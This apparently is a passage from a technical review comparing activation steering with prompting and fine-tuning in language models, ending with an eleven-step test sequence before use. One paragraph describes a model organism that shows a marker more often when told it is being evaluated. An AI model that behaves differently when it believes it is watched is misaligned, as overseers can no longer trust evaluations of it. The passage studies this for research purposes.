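Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, steering a token can change an attention head's output in exactly the same way as adding a token to the prompt. The proof covers only one attention head and holds the other activations fixed. For example, suppose the last token of a question has an attention weight of 1 before normalization, and a developer adds a prompt token with a weight of 3. Steering the last token instead gives the same output if it raises that token's weight to 4 and makes its content one quarter its own and three quarters the prompt token's.

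In tests on four models and five tasks, steering only a short span of tokens starting at the last prompt token, sometimes just that token, often preserved more capability than steering the whole answer to similar effect. The trade-off between steering effect and capability was competitive with prompting and sometimes better. SteerScope doesn't include this method, so its conclusions may not apply here. Brief steering still needs refusal tests because it acts on the opening of the answer.

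Fine-tuning makes sense when a change is permanent and there is enough training data, but it isn't always much better than steering. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on judging whether arguments are valid, regardless of whether their conclusions are believable. In Qwen 2.5 7B, steering scored 95.0 in English and fine-tuning scored 98.6. In other widely used languages, steering scored slightly higher, at 85.4 to 84.6. Performance on factual knowledge fell sharply as steering suppressed the content of the arguments, so the steering vector suits a model that only has to check logic.

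Researchers can often accept some damage from steering because nobody depends on the model's answers. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) notes that researchers can make vectors from examples alone, and that the resulting changes in behavior can reveal how a model represents a concept. Prompts can still work better as a research tool. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that produces a particular marker more often when a prompt says it is being evaluated. A sentence denying that the scenario was an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker and worked better than vectors. But a sentence saying that the model was deployed had much less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. The model has to interpret the claim in a prompt, so the prompt's effect is harder to attribute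 to one concept.

### Larger and newer models

All three benchmarks use models of at most 13 billion parameters, from generations well behind current ones. Results from AxBench suggest that prompting may improve more than steering as models improve. Between the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, the average score for prompting rose from 0.71 to 1.07, while the score for mean-difference vectors stayed at 0.24. Better instruction following makes prompting more effective but doesn't necessarily make a fixed vector more precise.

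*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on a combined score for success, coherence and variety. The smaller model did significantly better in 8 of 16 combinations of data and method, and the larger one in only 2. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* found that selective honesty steering preserved much of Llama 3.3 70B's general quality. A comparison as broad as SteerScope's, but on a current large model, would be more useful today than another test of Gemma 2.

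### A test sequence before use

The following sequence builds on Raj's procedure for choosing and confirming a setting.

1. Write down the effect needed and the largest acceptable loss on each test, with separate limits for harmful compliance and false refusals.
2. Measure the unsteered model in the number format, prompt template and languages it will use. Drop any benchmark on which it scores near chance.
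3. Write several prompts, including a forceful one, and record their effects and side effects. If one meets every limit, use it.
4. Sweep the vector's strength in fractions of the activation norm. Exclude strengths with many broken answers, then take the weakest one that reaches the needed effect within the limits.
5. Compare the vector with the best prompt, and with fine-tuning if that is an option, at equal effect.
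6. Freeze the layer, strength, steered tokens and any gate. On new questions, test the target behavior in free text, fluency, relevance, repetition, knowledge and written math.
7. Test refusal on plain harmful requests, jailbreaks run against the steered model, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and ordinary requests.
8. Test behaviors close to the target, sycophancy, invented facts and a few unrelated behaviors.
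9. For any side effect that matters, run random vectors of the same length.
10. Read about 50 answers, starting with those that scored highest on the target.
11. If any limit fails, return to step 4 and confirm the new setting on questions that no earlier round has used.
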